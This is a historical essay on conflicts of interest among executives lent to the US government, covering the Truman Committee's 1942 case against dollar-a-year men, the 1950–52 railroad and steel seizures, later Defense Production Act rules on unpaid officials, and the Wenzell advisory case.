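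Company presidents could earn much more. The papers of Representative Albert Gore of Tennessee at the Albert Gore Research Center (1942) include two examples from 1940 and 1941. The president of Celotex, which made building board, received $36,000 plus large bonuses, and the president of Nash-Kelvinator, which made cars and refrigerators, received $225,731. Gore wanted Congress to consider an overall ceiling on profits, prices, wages and salaries, so he had no reason to choose modest cases. Most dollar-a-year men ranked below company president, and $36,000 is probably a high estimate of what a typical one earned.

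Even so, an executive who went from $36,000 to $10,000 would have lost 72 percent of his salary, while the average pay of railroad officers fell by roughly 12 percent in 1918. Many people with a mortgage, insurance premiums and children in college could not have accepted such a loss for the length of a war, however patriotic they were. Requiring everyone to live on government pay would have favored the rich and people without dependents, who would not necessarily have known the most about steel production.

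The government could have paid the difference itself. Suppose that it had employed 1,000 executives who each earned $36,000 in business, and had matched their pay in full:

Top-up above a $10,000 salary: 1,000 × $26,000 = $26 million a year

Total pay: 1,000 × $36,000 = $36 million a year, or $3 million a month

The government spent $2,276 million on arms in January 1942, according to Time. Matching the pay of all 1,000 executives would have added about 13 cents to every $100 of that spending. If all of them had earned as much as the president of Nash-Kelvinator, matching their pay would have cost about $18.8 million a month, still less than 1 percent of arms spending.

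Taxpayers also bore part of the cost of company pay, because a company that deducted an absent executive's salary as a business expense paid less tax. At the ordinary rate of 31 percent that large corporations paid in 1941, deducting a $36,000 salary would have cost the Treasury about $11,000, and more if the company was also paying the excess-profits tax.

Congress would have had to vote for salaries several times its own while it was drafting men into the Army, and this, rather than the cost, was the real obstacle. Gore's papers suggest how such a vote might have gone. He told a congressional committee that overtime pay on naval contracts would come to about $4 billion, and compared this with the roughly $429 million that a naval appropriation bill provided for enlisted sailors. He was complaining about payments to civilian workers, and an official paid $36,000 would have been an even easier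 target.

Company pay avoided that vote, so the government could hire expensive people without anyone in Congress having to defend the expense. That was a considerable practical advantage in January 1942, but it also kept the public from seeing the price. If the government had openly paid an executive $36,000, taxpayers would have known what they were giving him, and he would have owed nothing to his old company for it. Because the company paid him instead, voters had to guess what, if anything, it received in return.

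A single parting payment, like those Boeing made in the early 1980s, would have been a compromise, because the company could not have threatened to cut it off. But it would have been less suited to a war of unknown length, because nobody in 1942 could calculate how many years of salary it had to replace.

### The fear of public attack

Nelson also told the senators that their committee was hampering him by frightening businessmen whom the war effort badly needed, according to the Truman Library's caption. An executive who went to Washington, when he could have stayed at home and kept his salary and good name, risked being named in a newspaper as a suspected profiteer, perhaps because of a decision he had made honestly and in a hurry.

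Nelson's claim is plausible but very hard to test. An executive who fears a Senate hearing can turn down a post by citing ill health or his company's needs, and nobody will record the real reason. Nelson was in a good position to know because he was doing the recruiting, but he also had an obvious interest in being left alone to do it.

Nelson's decision about contracts suggests that fear of criticism could be useful. He left the contracting power with the Army and Navy partly because he expected men from industry to attract "great criticism" if they held it. That expectation helped keep people on company pay away from the decisions where their conflict of interest was most obvious.

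The argument also fits awkwardly with the one about pay, because Nelson was asking the committee to spare his recruits from criticism that the terms of their employment had helped to provoke. Much of the suspicion arose because the companies were still paying these men. The Truman Committee had objected in its report that companies gained "less tangible" benefits from lending their executives, in a passage that the Trotskyist writer Albert Glotzer (1942) quoted with approval. An executive on a full government salary would have been less exposed to that charge, though critics could still have asked where he expected to work after the war.

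Nelson kept his dollar-a-year men, and the committee continued to investigate them. Later in 1942, Truman submitted a Senate report on Robert R. Guthrie's charges about how such men had handled the conversion of civilian industries to war work (Truman, 1942).

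## The Truman Committee's case against the dollar-a-year men

The Senate created its Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program in March 1941, after Harry Truman, a Missouri Democrat who had once owned a small business, warned against letting defense contracts enrich big companies and ruin small ones. Truman chaired the seven-member committee and meant it to be a "benevolent policeman", according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Special Committee to Investigate the National Defense Program*.

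The senators had already published their case against the dollar-a-year men when Donald Nelson defended his use of them before the committee on January 28, 1942. *Investigation of national defense program* (Truman, 1942) presented the case to the Senate as part of a 288-page annual report. On January 16, the Senate ordered 3,000 extra copies for the committee's use (Congressional Record, 1942).

### Influence beyond a single contract

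The committee's main argument against the dollar-a-year men would hold even if none of them ever steered orders to his own company. At least one newspaper took the committee to be accusing them of doing that, but the argument was broader. *The Truman and Vinson Reports* (Glotzer, 1942), published in a Trotskyist magazine, reproduced the central passages.

At OPM, the WPB's predecessor, every important procurement contract needed the approval of dollar-a-year men or others serving without government pay, so it had to conform to what the committee called "their theories of business". Because these men came from the largest companies, the committee concluded that the whole defense program needed those companies' approval before it could go ahead.

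A company could gain from this arrangement even if the executive it lent never handled its contracts. Suppose a truck maker lends an executive who stays out of every decision about his employer. The Army proposes to split an order for trailers among twenty small workshops, none of which has any connection with him. He advises against it because he sincerely thinks small workshops are unreliable, so the Army offers the work as one large contract instead. His employer can now bid for it against three or four big rivals.

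The committee expected dollar-a-year men to think that only companies like their own could handle defense work, and that the war was too urgent to spend time looking for smaller ones. It thought they would not want to make a large company subcontract work that it could do profitably itself. It also expected them to hesitate to make producers of scarce materials expand, even at government expense, if the extra capacity might depress profits after the war.

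The last opinion on the list concerned the conversion of civilian factories. The committee thought that large companies preferred to keep their civilian factories running and have the government help pay for additional plants to do the war work. Some invented figures show why. A washing-machine maker earns $100,000 a month from its factory, and would earn $80,000 a month if it made gun mounts there instead:

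Convert the factory: $80,000 a month

Keep the factory and run a second one for the government: $100,000 + $80,000 = $180,000 a month

The company naturally prefers to build a second plant rather than convert its existing one. Conversion would serve the Army better, because a new plant takes many months to build and uses steel and machine tools that are already scarce. An official who has spent his career in the washing-machine business may see the company's preference as common sense.

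The committee's figures for the car industry suggest how much companies could lose by switching to military production. Ford, Chrysler and General Motors together made $431 million in the first nine months of 1941, according to Glotzer's summary, compared with $408 million in 1940 and $296 million in 1939. Companies doing so well from peacetime products had little reason to hurry the switch.

### The "subconscious" bias and the payroll remedy

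The committee thought that even honest dollar-a-year men could do harm. It wrote that they "subconsciously reflect the opinions and conclusions which they formerly reached" as managers of large businesses. These opinions concerned competition from the government, taxes, who should pay for new plants, and how much profit a war contract should allow.

Amortization, which the committee also mentioned, is an example of how such an opinion could matter. It means writing off the cost of a plant against taxable profits over a number of years. A company that writes off a $10 million plant over five years can deduct $2 million a year, but over twenty years it can deduct only $500,000 a year. A manager who has spent years arguing for quick write-offs will probably still find them reasonable when he works for the government. He may be right that companies will not build without them, but perhaps no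 one involved in the decision will be inclined to argue the other side.

The committee also considered the men's prospects after the war. *What the Truman Report Revealed And What Should Be Done About It* (Howe, 1942) quotes the committee's observation that the men were dealing with the welfare of "the class of clients by whom they were formerly employed". They naturally expected the same class to employ them again. The word "class" matters because a steel executive who hopes for a good job after the war has reason to stay on good terms with every steel company, including his own company's rivals.

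The committee proposed a modest remedy. It wanted the government to pay the dollar-a-year men, and it wanted the men to end their financial relationship with their companies. This was close to the Railroad Administration's severance rule of 1918, though with more emphasis on pay and less on company posts.

According to Glotzer, business newspapers complained that the committee had generalized too much and should have named the guilty individuals. The complaint was partly fair, because an official can hardly defend himself against a charge of unconscious bias. But if the problem was an outlook that several hundred men shared, naming and removing the worst ten would have done little to fix it.

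### What the contract figures show

The committee also found that from June 1, 1940 to April 30, 1941, the Army and Navy gave contracts worth almost $3 billion to 66 firms whose officials had served the government for a dollar a year. *A New “Truman” Investigative Committee* (2006), by the House Appropriations Committee Democratic Staff, quotes this figure from Truman's memoirs in arguing for a similar investigation of contracts in Iraq. The staff treated the conflict of interest as obvious because, in their view, the executives controlled the contracts their companies wanted.

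The number is weaker evidence than it looks. The government borrowed executives from companies that made what it needed, and it bought from the same companies, so there would have been a large overlap between companies that lent executives and companies that won contracts even if every official had been impartial. About seven of the eleven months came before Roosevelt set up OPM in January 1941, so much of the money cannot reflect the approval system the committee described. And the Army and Navy, not the borrowed executives, awarded the contracts.

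A better test would compare companies that lent executives with similar companies that did not. Two aircraft makers, for example, might each start with 10 percent of military orders. If one lent a vice-president and its share rose to 15 percent, while the other lent nobody and its share rose to 14 percent, most of the first company's gain would have come from something that benefited both, such as the Army's growing need for their type of airplane. Later statistical studies of wartime contracting have attempted such comparisons.

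The figure does show how widespread the potential conflicts were. At least 66 contractors had, or had recently had, someone in government who understood their business and might want to return to it. That would be a reason for precautions even if nobody had yet done anything wrong.

The committee's complaint about aircraft orders has similar limits. The committee reported in January 1942 that 19 favored manufacturers had received most of the orders and loans, while dozens of other aircraft companies could not get substantial contracts. That could have happened because officials from large companies distrusted small ones, or because most of the small companies had never built a bomber.

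### Aluminum

The committee had found a clearer conflict the previous spring. In May 1941 it learned that the country was producing far too little aluminum for the airplanes it planned to build. Aluminum then made up more than half of an airplane's weight. According to the House staff's account, a panel of representatives from leading companies controlled the allocation of aluminum ore. Many of these companies wanted aluminum for products other than aircraft.

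Truman objected that the members seemed to represent du Pont, General Motors and others with the greatest interest in the outcome. "The fellow who is most vitally interested makes the decision," he complained. This accusation was more straightforward than the one about subconscious opinions. A company representative was helping to divide up a scarce material that his own company wanted, and whatever he secured for it left less for others.

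The panel's conflict of interest explains less about the shortage itself. Companies that use aluminum generally want more of it on the market, because that makes it easier and cheaper to buy. A General Motors representative had a reason to claim too large a share, but no obvious reason to keep the total supply small. A producer could have had one, because it would be left with any excess capacity after the war.

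Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, blamed the main producer, the Aluminum Company of America. He told the committee that if the United States lost the war, the company's recalcitrance might be the reason, testimony that Time called startling even for him. His accusation fits the committee's later argument about producers who did not want to expand, but it concerned a private company's conduct. Aluminum users on a government panel could not have caused that conduct, although officials who sympathized with the company might have been slow to challenge it.

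The House staff credits the committee with prompting the government to invest in new aluminum plants, which helped keep the aircraft assembly lines supplied. The new plants would relieve the shortage regardless of who paid the officials who allocated the metal.

The senators were still unhappy with the government's treatment of the aluminum industry in early 1944. They found that the government had lent $25 million to the Canadian company under the same ownership as the Aluminum Company of America, at 2 percent interest and without collateral. It had charged Reynolds, the only American competitor, 4 percent and had taken a first mortgage. On $25 million, the difference would come to $500,000 a year. The terms favored the established company, but they do not show that a dollar-a-year man had any part in setting them.

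### The Guthrie affair

The most serious accusation came from inside the War Production Board (WPB). In February 1942 the board was urging manufacturers to convert. *Victory* (1942) announced that the typewriter industry would start making guns. According to the board's *Converting Industry* (1942), Nelson explained to trade paper editors on February 13 why industry had to convert, and Philip D. Reed, who headed the board's industry branches, explained the procedure.

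About a month later, Robert R. Guthrie resigned as chief of the board's textile, clothing and equipage division, and a couple of his assistants left with him, Time reported in an article on Nelson's first 60 days. He said the agency's dollar-a-year men were generally acting as a brake on the war effort. His charges concerned how they were running the conversion program, especially in industries that made consumer durables.

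An early account in the Trotskyist newspaper *The Militant* described the quarrel differently. In *Guthrie Resignation Shows Bosses Can’t Plan Production*, Roland (1942) wrote that Guthrie was protesting against uncooperative textile and leather manufacturers, not against his superiors or the government. Roland was probably wrong about this, since both houses of Congress went on to investigate what Guthrie had said about dollar-a-year men, and Roland wanted to show that no capitalist government could plan production.

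Roland's account is still useful because it describes resistance outside the government. He pointed out that the board depended on cooperation from factory owners, and that owners who expected material shortages to put them out of business had a strong reason to obstruct it. Any officials would therefore have faced some delay. The investigators had to determine whether these officials had made it worse by sympathizing with the owners.

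Truman submitted the committee's findings on the affair in a 32-page report, also titled *Investigation of national defense program* (1942). Four further pages covered the conversion program and the changes the committee thought the board needed. According to the U.S. Senate Historical Office, the senators concluded in June 1942 that the dollar-a-year men could not escape a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries". They suggested that these loyalties had delayed maximum war production.

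This conclusion supported Guthrie on the main point. In January the senators had only described opinions that might lead officials to go easy on civilian industry, but by June they linked those loyalties to an actual delay in the war effort.

The House Military Affairs Committee looked into the matter separately. May (1942) submitted a 12-page interim report, *Investigation of national defense program*, to the House on Guthrie's resignation and his accusations about dollar-a-year men.

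It is hard to say how much of the delay the borrowed executives caused, because factories also needed orders before they could convert, and the armed services could not always place them. *Discussion of Truman Committee Report*, a reply defending the board's Aircraft Branch against criticism by one of Truman's subcommittees in April 1942, gives an example. The branch had repeatedly urged the services to place orders with certain companies because it foresaw a drop in output nine months to a year later. According to the reply, the services lacked the money to sign in almost every case.

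Time's *The Pain and the Necessity* compared Guthrie's charge with a remark in the London *Economist* about British businessmen in government posts. The *Economist* thought it only human for a man who had spent his life in a trade, and expected to return to it, to hesitate over a painful necessity and to see "the pain more clearly than the necessity". An official who has to close down an industry knows which factories will go idle and which dealers will fail, and may know some of the people involved. He has a much vaguer idea of the soldiers who will go without equipment if he waits another month. The *Economist* attributed the hesitation to the man's past and expected future in the trade, which don't depend on who is paying him now.

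### How the dispute with Nelson ended

Nelson won the argument and kept his men on company pay. The committee could question officials and publish its findings, but it could not make him dismiss anyone or change how they were paid.

The committee had more success with the organization of war production. The Senate Historical Office credits its reports of waste and corruption with pushing the administration to centralize the work under the WPB. From January 1942 one man was responsible for that work, so the senators knew whom to hold accountable. The committee had also survived calls from critics in the White House and Congress to dissolve it when the United States entered the war. Its members had replied that their work was now more vital than ever.

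The committee therefore became a partial substitute for the reform it had failed to get. An executive on loan to the government who delayed an order might have to explain the delay to senators who liked publicity. Time judged in 1943 that the committee's curiosity had been a great deterrent to waste. Public questioning may be better at discouraging a man from favoring his own company than at correcting an opinion he sincerely holds and can defend at a hearing. Time also expected the committee's second annual report to criticize many of the same men and raise some of the same problems as the first.

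Truman wanted contracts distributed more broadly when he proposed the committee, but by early 1944, 100 firms held 70 percent of all war contracts, according to the committee's figures, and in 1942, 12 of them had earned more than ten times their average prewar profit. By early 1944 the senators were praising war production as a magnificent achievement, but they warned that the largest steel companies would come out of the war stronger than they had entered it.

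### What a government salary could not change

Critics on the far left objected to the remedy almost at once, arguing that a government salary would not change the men's opinions if those came from years of managing large companies. Howe pointed out that men who resigned from their companies would still be dealing with the businesses they expected to work for later. Glotzer thought the senators had refuted their own proposal by using the word "subconsciously".

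The objection is valid but proves less than Howe and Glotzer believed. They wanted to replace private ownership altogether, but the managers of a publicly owned steel industry would also have had their own habits of thought. A union official put in charge of a mill, for example, would probably have brought the union's opinions about staffing and hours.

The objection also assumes that the bias came entirely from earlier experience. People often find it easier to believe things that suit whoever is paying them, and they may not notice it. An official whose company still paid him every month had a continuing reason to see things as the company did. If the government had paid him instead, that reason would have gone, and some of his opinions might have shifted over a long war. The committee offered no evidence about how much of the bias came from current pay rather than earlier experience, so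 it could not say how much good its remedy would do.

Requiring executives to resign from their companies could even have made one incentive worse. An executive on leave could reasonably expect to get his old job back if he did competent work in Washington, but one who had resigned would need a new job, most likely at a company he was now regulating. He would have been freer to offend his old firm but might have been more anxious to please the rest of the industry. The government could have reduced this risk by barring former officials from the industry for a time, but fewer executives would then have agreed to serve.

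The dollar-a-year men may have been right about small companies. The committee attributed their doubts to their background, but someone can have a biased reason for a correct belief. The Senate Historical Office quotes a historian's judgment that bringing tens of thousands of small enterprises into the war effort efficiently "was never feasible". In April 1942 the Aircraft Branch put subcontracting at an average of about 25 percent of the large aircraft factories' work. That figure could mean that the large companies were hoarding work, or that only a quarter of it was suitable for others. Deciding between the two would require evidence about what the smaller firms could make.

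Business background did not always determine a person's opinions either. Nelson came from Sears, Roebuck, which sold consumer goods on an enormous scale, yet he pushed to convert the factories that made them. Roland described Guthrie, who accused businessmen of protecting their industries, as a former sewing-machine monopolist. If that is correct, Guthrie had come from a business much like theirs.

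Recusal would not have helped much against a shared bias. If ten officials from ten large companies all distrust small suppliers, one who steps aside from his own company's business leaves the decision to nine others who agree with him. Officials from small companies or unions could have offset the bias, but only if they had enough authority to overrule the executives.

The senators wanted industry experience as much as Nelson did, and they did not consistently push for people from outside the big companies. In its April 1942 criticism of aircraft planning, the subcommittee asked the board to appoint a trained production executive "drafted from the industry" and repeated a complaint that the board did not have a single first-rate aircraft production man.

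The Aircraft Branch replied that it already had plenty of industry experience. It said that thirteen of its sixteen top executives had worked directly in the aircraft industry, for an average of seventeen years. T. P. Wright, its assistant chief, had been a vice president and general manager at Curtiss-Wright, a leading aircraft manufacturer. Five others had also worked for Curtiss companies or represented them abroad, and one was on indefinite leave from the manufacturers he had represented in South America. The branch presented this as proof of competence, and it may well have been. But if Curtiss-Wright had a characteristic way of building airplanes or judging which suppliers to trust, six of the sixteen people planning the country's aircraft production had probably learned it, and they would have kept it even while the government paid their salaries.

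## Leaving company officers in charge under government authority

As a senator, Harry Truman wanted executives to end their financial ties to their companies before working for the government. As President, he seized the country's major railroads in 1950 and most of its steel mills in 1952, and both times he left the companies' officers in charge. He wanted to prevent strikes during the Korean War and had no plan to change how the companies ran the railroads or made steel.

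Governments leave company officers in charge so that a short seizure disturbs management as little as possible. The officers keep their positions and act in the government's name until the owners get their business back. They don't have to resign, sell shares or give up their salaries, so they keep all their ties to their companies.

### The argument from continuity

An emergency seizure leaves little time to find new managers. Truman signed the steel order at 9:50 p.m. on April 8, 1952, according to the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10340* (1952). Charles Sawyer, his Secretary of Commerce, took possession of the mills at midnight, one minute before the strike deadline. Nobody could have recruited managers for dozens of steel companies in two hours. The government had been involved in the dispute since December and could have started looking earlier, but it would have had to ask able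 people to leave their jobs for posts that might last a few weeks.

Officers who already know the business also need little supervision. Kirkpatrick (2007) reports in *When an Army at war must help at home* that the Army assigned only 46 officers, a sergeant and eight civilian clerks to full-time railroad work, although it had taken over the lines of 194 companies. It needed so few people because it stayed in the background and stepped in only when something threatened to stop the trains. In January 1952, for example, a blizzard trapped a luxury train with 226 people aboard in the Sierra Nevada. The Army sent troops with tracked snow vehicles, who worked alongside the railroad's managers and state highway crews.

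A railroad that has kept its officers, contracts and accounts can also return to private operation almost at once. On May 23, 1952, Truman approved the return of the railroads, and the Secretary of the Army ended federal control the same day. If the Army had replaced the railroads' presidents, the owners would have had to keep the government's choices or replace them.

By 1950 this was a familiar procedure. According to the legal website Lawfare, the government seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times during the Second World War. In one seizure, according to Time's *LABOR* (1944), two Army officers brought a mimeographed copy of the President's order to the Union Pacific's headquarters in Omaha. Truman also seized the railroads in 1946, and the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1946) contains almost the same instructions about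 management that he gave in 1950.

### Railroad presidents in the Army

Truman signed Executive Order 10155 on August 25, 1950, three days before a national railroad strike was due to begin. He put the railroads under the Secretary of the Army, but told him to let their managements carry on "to the maximum degree possible consistent with the purposes of this order". The order, printed in the Truman Library's *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1950), kept the companies' boards, officers and employees running the trains in the companies' names. It let the companies continue to pay dividends unless the Secretary directed otherwise, and kept pay and working conditions the same until he or the President changed them.

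Karl Bendetsen, the assistant secretary who took charge, had never operated a railroad. He divided the country into seven regions and staffed them with reserve officers recalled to active duty. According to the Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's *Dispute Between the Railway Carriers and Four Operating Brotherhoods* (1951), all seven regional directors were, in civilian life, top executives of the seized railroads. The committee listed the presidents of six companies, including the Southern, the Baltimore & Ohio and the New York Central. A vice president of the Pennsylvania, who was a reserve brigadier general, assisted the Army's chief of operations.

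Railroad presidents therefore served as Army officers, as some technology executives began to do in 2025. The committee did not report the presidents' ranks or who paid them. Officers on active duty would normally have drawn Army pay, but the railroads may also have paid them.

Unlike the Railroad Administration in 1918, the Army did not plan to move traffic from one company to another, so a regional director had fewer chances to favor his own railroad over a rival. The more serious conflict of interest was between the railroads and their workers.

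### What the unions objected to

The hardest issue in the dispute was the pay of yardmen, who worked on trains in the railroad yards. They worked 48 hours a week and wanted a 40-hour week for the same weekly pay, which meant an hourly raise of about 31 cents. Two of the unions, representing trainmen and conductors, had asked Truman in a telegram on August 4, 1950, to seize the railroads.

Railroad executives held almost every senior post in the Army organization that ran the seized railroads. The Army had appointed no union members to it and had not asked the unions for advice. Union witnesses complained about this to the Senate committee, which concluded that workers were bound to see the government's decisions as "simply those of management, further armed with the power of Government".

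A pay order in February 1951 made the complaint more concrete. In December, negotiators for both sides had signed a tentative settlement that would have raised yardmen's pay by 25 cents an hour in two steps. The unions rejected it in January, and yardmen at nearly all the important terminals began reporting sick. On February 8 the Army announced that anyone who did not return within 48 hours or prove he was unable to work would lose his job and seniority. It also raised the yardmen's pay by 12 cents an hour.

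Suppose a railroad employed 1,000 yardmen, each working 48 hours a week all year:

The Army's raise: 1,000 × 48 × 52 × $0.12 = about $300,000 a year

The December terms: 1,000 × 48 × 52 × $0.25 = $624,000 a year

The lower raise saved this railroad about $324,000 a year, and its owners could expect to keep the money. Bendetsen told the committee that he hoped to exchange releases with each company when the seizure ended. The company would give up its claims for compensation, and the government would give up its claim to the profits. The owners would also bear any losses.

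The executives who advised Bendetsen thus worked for companies that would pay for any raise he granted. This does not prove that they kept the raise down. The Army may have thought it unwise to give the unions everything in a settlement they had just rejected, and Truman's order allowed a final settlement to apply retroactively, which could have wiped out the saving. But the unions could tell their members that management had imposed the raise during negotiations, which the committee noted would have been an unfair labor practice by an employer in any other industry. Even if the executives' advice was honest, suspicion of it made a settlement harder to reach.

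It also gave the owners less reason to settle quickly. During the seizure the railroads kept their revenue, and the Army went to court to stop strikes. Judges fined the trainmen's union a total of $100,000 for contempt. The committee warned that such protection can relieve one side of the need to bargain, and it wanted seizure to be risky and unattractive for both sides. But the unions had prolonged the dispute too, and the regional directors had no power to decide when federal control ended. The trainmen settled in May 1951. The other three unions held out for another year, so the seizure lasted 21 months, only five months less than federal control in the First World War.

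The conductors' union later regretted what it had asked for. In 1952 it joined two other railroad unions in a brief to the Supreme Court. In *Brief for Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers, Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen*, O'Brien, Weyand and colleagues argued that Congress had rejected seizure as inconsistent with collective bargaining.

The Senate committee approved of commissioning the executives and credited Bendetsen with keeping the trains running so smoothly that the public noticed no difference. But it thought he should have given experienced union people equally responsible posts. Although this would have left every conflict of interest in place, Bendetsen would have heard from people who stood to gain from a raise as well as from people whose companies would pay for it. Three Republican senators, Robert Taft, Alexander Smith and Richard Nixon, dissented from the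 report and accused the majority of lacking objectivity about the dispute, but they did not challenge its account of who had staffed the regions.

### Steel presidents whose companies sued

On April 8, 1952, Sawyer sent telegrams to the steel company presidents, who remained civilians, calling on each "as a loyal and patriotic citizen" to serve as Operating Manager for the United States of his own company's properties. The Supreme Court's *Transcript of Record* (1952) includes the telegram and a list of recipients, among them Benjamin Fairless of U.S. Steel and Arthur Homer of Bethlehem Steel. Sawyer told them to fly the American flag, keep separate books for the period of government operation, and otherwise follow "previously prevailing practices". As in the railroad seizure, the companies could keep paying dividends.

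Lawyers for Bethlehem, Republic and Youngstown Sheet & Tube were in court the next day, asking a judge to stop the seizure. According to the Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the companies obeyed Sawyer's orders "under protest" while they sued him. J. Lester Mauthe, Youngstown's president, was therefore managing its mills for the government while his company tried to get them back. A company that believes a seizure is illegal may properly challenge it, but the managements were plainly still on their companies' side after Sawyer's telegram.

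The steel companies disagreed with the government mainly about wages. A federal board had recommended terms that the union accepted and the companies rejected. The government's *Brief for Petitioner* suggested that the main obstacle was perhaps the companies' demand for a price increase to cover any raise. In the railroad order Truman had left pay unchanged for the time being, but in the steel order he told Sawyer to set the terms of employment. Herman Spoerer, Youngstown's director of industrial relations, swore on April 23 that Sawyer was about to order a raise. Spoerer believed it would cost the company millions of dollars a year that it could never recover. If Sawyer had gone ahead, Mauthe, as the government's manager, would have had to pay a raise that his own company was asking a court to forbid.

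The companies therefore wanted the seizure to end before Sawyer could act. The steelworkers' union sided with the government, and in *Brief for the United Steelworkers of America, CIO as Amicus Curiae*, Goldberg, Harris and colleagues defended the President's power to seize the mills. The steelworkers' and railroad unions probably disagreed about seizure partly because they expected different things from it. The steelworkers hoped for a raise, while the railroad workers had had their pay frozen and then received about half of what the companies had tentatively accepted.

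Leaving the presidents in charge gave the owners considerable protection even while they were suing. Walter Watson, Youngstown's first vice president, swore that government agents might reveal trade secrets to competitors, neglect customers, or damage the plants through inexperience. These fears would have been reasonable if Sawyer had brought in outsiders, but he had put Youngstown's own president in charge. Government lawyers likewise argued in court that the companies had not shown irreparable harm, because they could claim damages later and their managements were still in control.

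The *Brief for Petitioner* reports that the union called off its strike and the mills kept up full production for almost three weeks, until a district judge ruled against the seizure. *Executive Order 10340 (1952)* (Fisher, 1986) states that the Supreme Court declared Truman's order invalid on June 2, 1952.

### What a government can expect from company managers

A government that only wants production to continue can usually rely on company managers, because their companies earn nothing from idle mills. In 1950, the railroads' owners expected to keep the profits, so a railroad president who cared only about his stockholders still had a good reason to run the trains well. He arguably had a better reason than a railroad president in 1918, whose company had a guaranteed income.

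The arrangement becomes riskier when the government wants something that will cost the owners money, especially when officials can't easily check whether a manager has obeyed. A raise is easy to check because workers will complain if the company doesn't pay the extra 12 cents. The government can set the amount itself and leave the company to pay it, provided that it has independent advice about what the amount should be, but Bendetsen had little such advice.

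Many other orders depend on a manager's effort and judgment. Suppose the government tells a steel president to teach a competitor his company's best method of making armor plate. He can send his least useful engineers, or hand over accurate instructions that leave out the small adjustments that make the process work. If the competitor's plate then cracks, officials will find it very hard to tell whether he held something back or the method is difficult to learn. McAdoo had a similar problem diverting traffic in 1918, before he removed the railroad presidents from operations.

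A government could keep the existing officers through the first emergency and replace them when it wants more than continued production. Sawyer left himself that option by appointing the steel presidents only "until further notice". But to replace them, he would have needed other people who could run a steel company, and keeping the presidents had let him put off looking for them.

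## Allowing ties under disclosure, recusal and waiver: the law since 1950

Truman's seizures of the railroads and steel mills ended in 1952, but another Korean War measure, the Defense Production Act of 1950, still affects how the United States borrows executives. The Act gave the President power to decide which orders companies must fill first and to allocate scarce materials. It also let him employ people "of outstanding experience and ability" without pay.

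The argument for letting executives keep their company ties is that a tie does harm only when it influences a decision. A government that knows an official owns shares in a copper company can keep him out of decisions about copper and still use his knowledge of zinc. It loses fewer recruits than it would under McAdoo's severance rule of 1918, and it protects the public better than Donald Nelson's dollar-a-year arrangement did in 1942. But this works only if someone recognizes the conflict in time and the affected decisions are few enough to reassign.

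### Unpaid executives under the Defense Production Act

At first, Congress did little to restrict these unpaid officials, or WOCs. The House Judiciary Committee, under Emanuel Celler, a Brooklyn Democrat, began to examine them in July 1955. The first hearings focused on possible conflicts of interest in the Business and Defense Services Administration, a Commerce Department agency that dealt with particular industries, according to the catalogue entry for the committee's *WOC's and Government Advisory Groups* (1955). Celler's antitrust subcommittee held more hearings that autumn and published an interim report on April 24, 1956.

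On August 9, 1955, four days after the first round of hearings ended, Congress put strict conditions on the use of WOCs. The hearings may have encouraged this, but the report could not have, because it came out eight months later.

Most of the conditions are still in the U.S. Code. The government must use full-time salaried employees as far as possible and should normally appoint WOCs only as advisers or consultants. It can give a WOC another kind of post only if the work requires outstanding experience that it cannot get from a full-time salaried person. On policy matters, a WOC may only advise the salaried officials who make the decisions. The head of the agency must certify in writing that the appointment is necessary, that the job requires outstanding ability, that the appointee has it, and that the agency could not find a qualified person on a full-time salary.

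Nelson had claimed to follow a similar recruitment policy during the Second World War, but the 1955 law required an agency head to sign a statement about each appointment. The limit on policy decisions was a larger change, because many of Nelson's men had run the branches that dealt with whole industries, and a WOC could no longer set policy in such a post. This limit is weaker than it sounds, because a salaried official who knows little about steel may accept whatever the steel executive recommends.

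Congress also required each WOC to publish a list in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, of the companies in which he was an officer or director or owned shares. The list had to include any such ties from the sixty days before his appointment, so he could not avoid disclosure by selling his shares just beforehand. He had to report changes every six months.

Later amendments made less of this information public. Since 1992 the agency has had to publish only the WOC's name, post and private employer. If the general ethics law does not require a WOC to file a public financial report, he files a confidential one with the agency. A competitor can therefore find out that a WOC works for a steel company, but not necessarily that he also owns shares in a shipyard.

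For decades the Act also provided exemptions from the criminal laws on conflicts of interest. The President could exempt three groups from several of these laws, including the 1917 ban on outside pay: consultants, volunteers and members of a reserve of executives trained for emergencies. WOCs had a separate exemption, with some exceptions. Congress removed all of these exemptions in 2009, and the Act now exempts nobody from the general conflict laws. Congress also deleted an instruction that agency heads avoid conflicts "to as great an extent as possible", and reduced official surveys of WOC appointments from at least one every three months to one every two years.

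### An investment banker at the Budget Bureau

While Celler's subcommittee held its hearings, a dispute over another unpaid adviser was on its way to court. The Supreme Court decided it in *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co.* (1961), and its opinion describes in unusual detail how a conflict of interest develops when almost everyone involved knows about it.

Adolphe Wenzell was a vice president and director of First Boston, a leading investment bank. In May 1953 the bank's chairman, George Woods, offered the new Eisenhower administration the firm's help in reducing the government's role in business. The Bureau of the Budget wanted a study of the subsidies going to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power producer, and Woods suggested Wenzell. Wenzell worked in Washington one or two days a week for $10 a day plus travel expenses. He kept his First Boston salary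 and his yearly bonus, which depended on the business he brought in.

Wenzell had access to confidential TVA files. His September report included unsolicited recommendations that private or municipal plants meet future demand for power in the TVA's territory. Joseph Dodge, the budget director, told him not to show the report to anyone, but Wenzell showed it to Woods.

The bureau called him back in January 1954. Dodge had refused to fund a new TVA power plant and wanted private companies to build one near Memphis instead. It would supply the TVA, replacing the power that the TVA was providing to the Atomic Energy Commission. Wenzell was to advise on the interest rate at which the builders could borrow. Rowland Hughes, Dodge's assistant director, also asked him to use his influence with the utility executives to get them to act quickly.

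The interest rate was important because the government would pay for the power at a price that reflected the cost of borrowing. The eventual financing plan called for up to $120 million in bonds and notes. If the builders assumed a rate a quarter of a percentage point too high, the excess would be:

0.25% × $120 million = $300,000 a year

On a flight to New York, Edgar Dixon, who headed one of the two utility groups behind the project, asked Wenzell as a "personal favor" to find out what rate First Boston would expect. Wenzell consulted his colleagues at the bank and gave Dixon a figure. He later put his opinion in a letter on First Boston's stationery and signed it as an officer of the bank. Dixon and his partner, Eugene Yates, relied on this advice in the proposal they submitted on February 25. When government analysts found that their plan would cost over $7 million more a year than the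 TVA's plant, Wenzell helped edit the utilities' reply.

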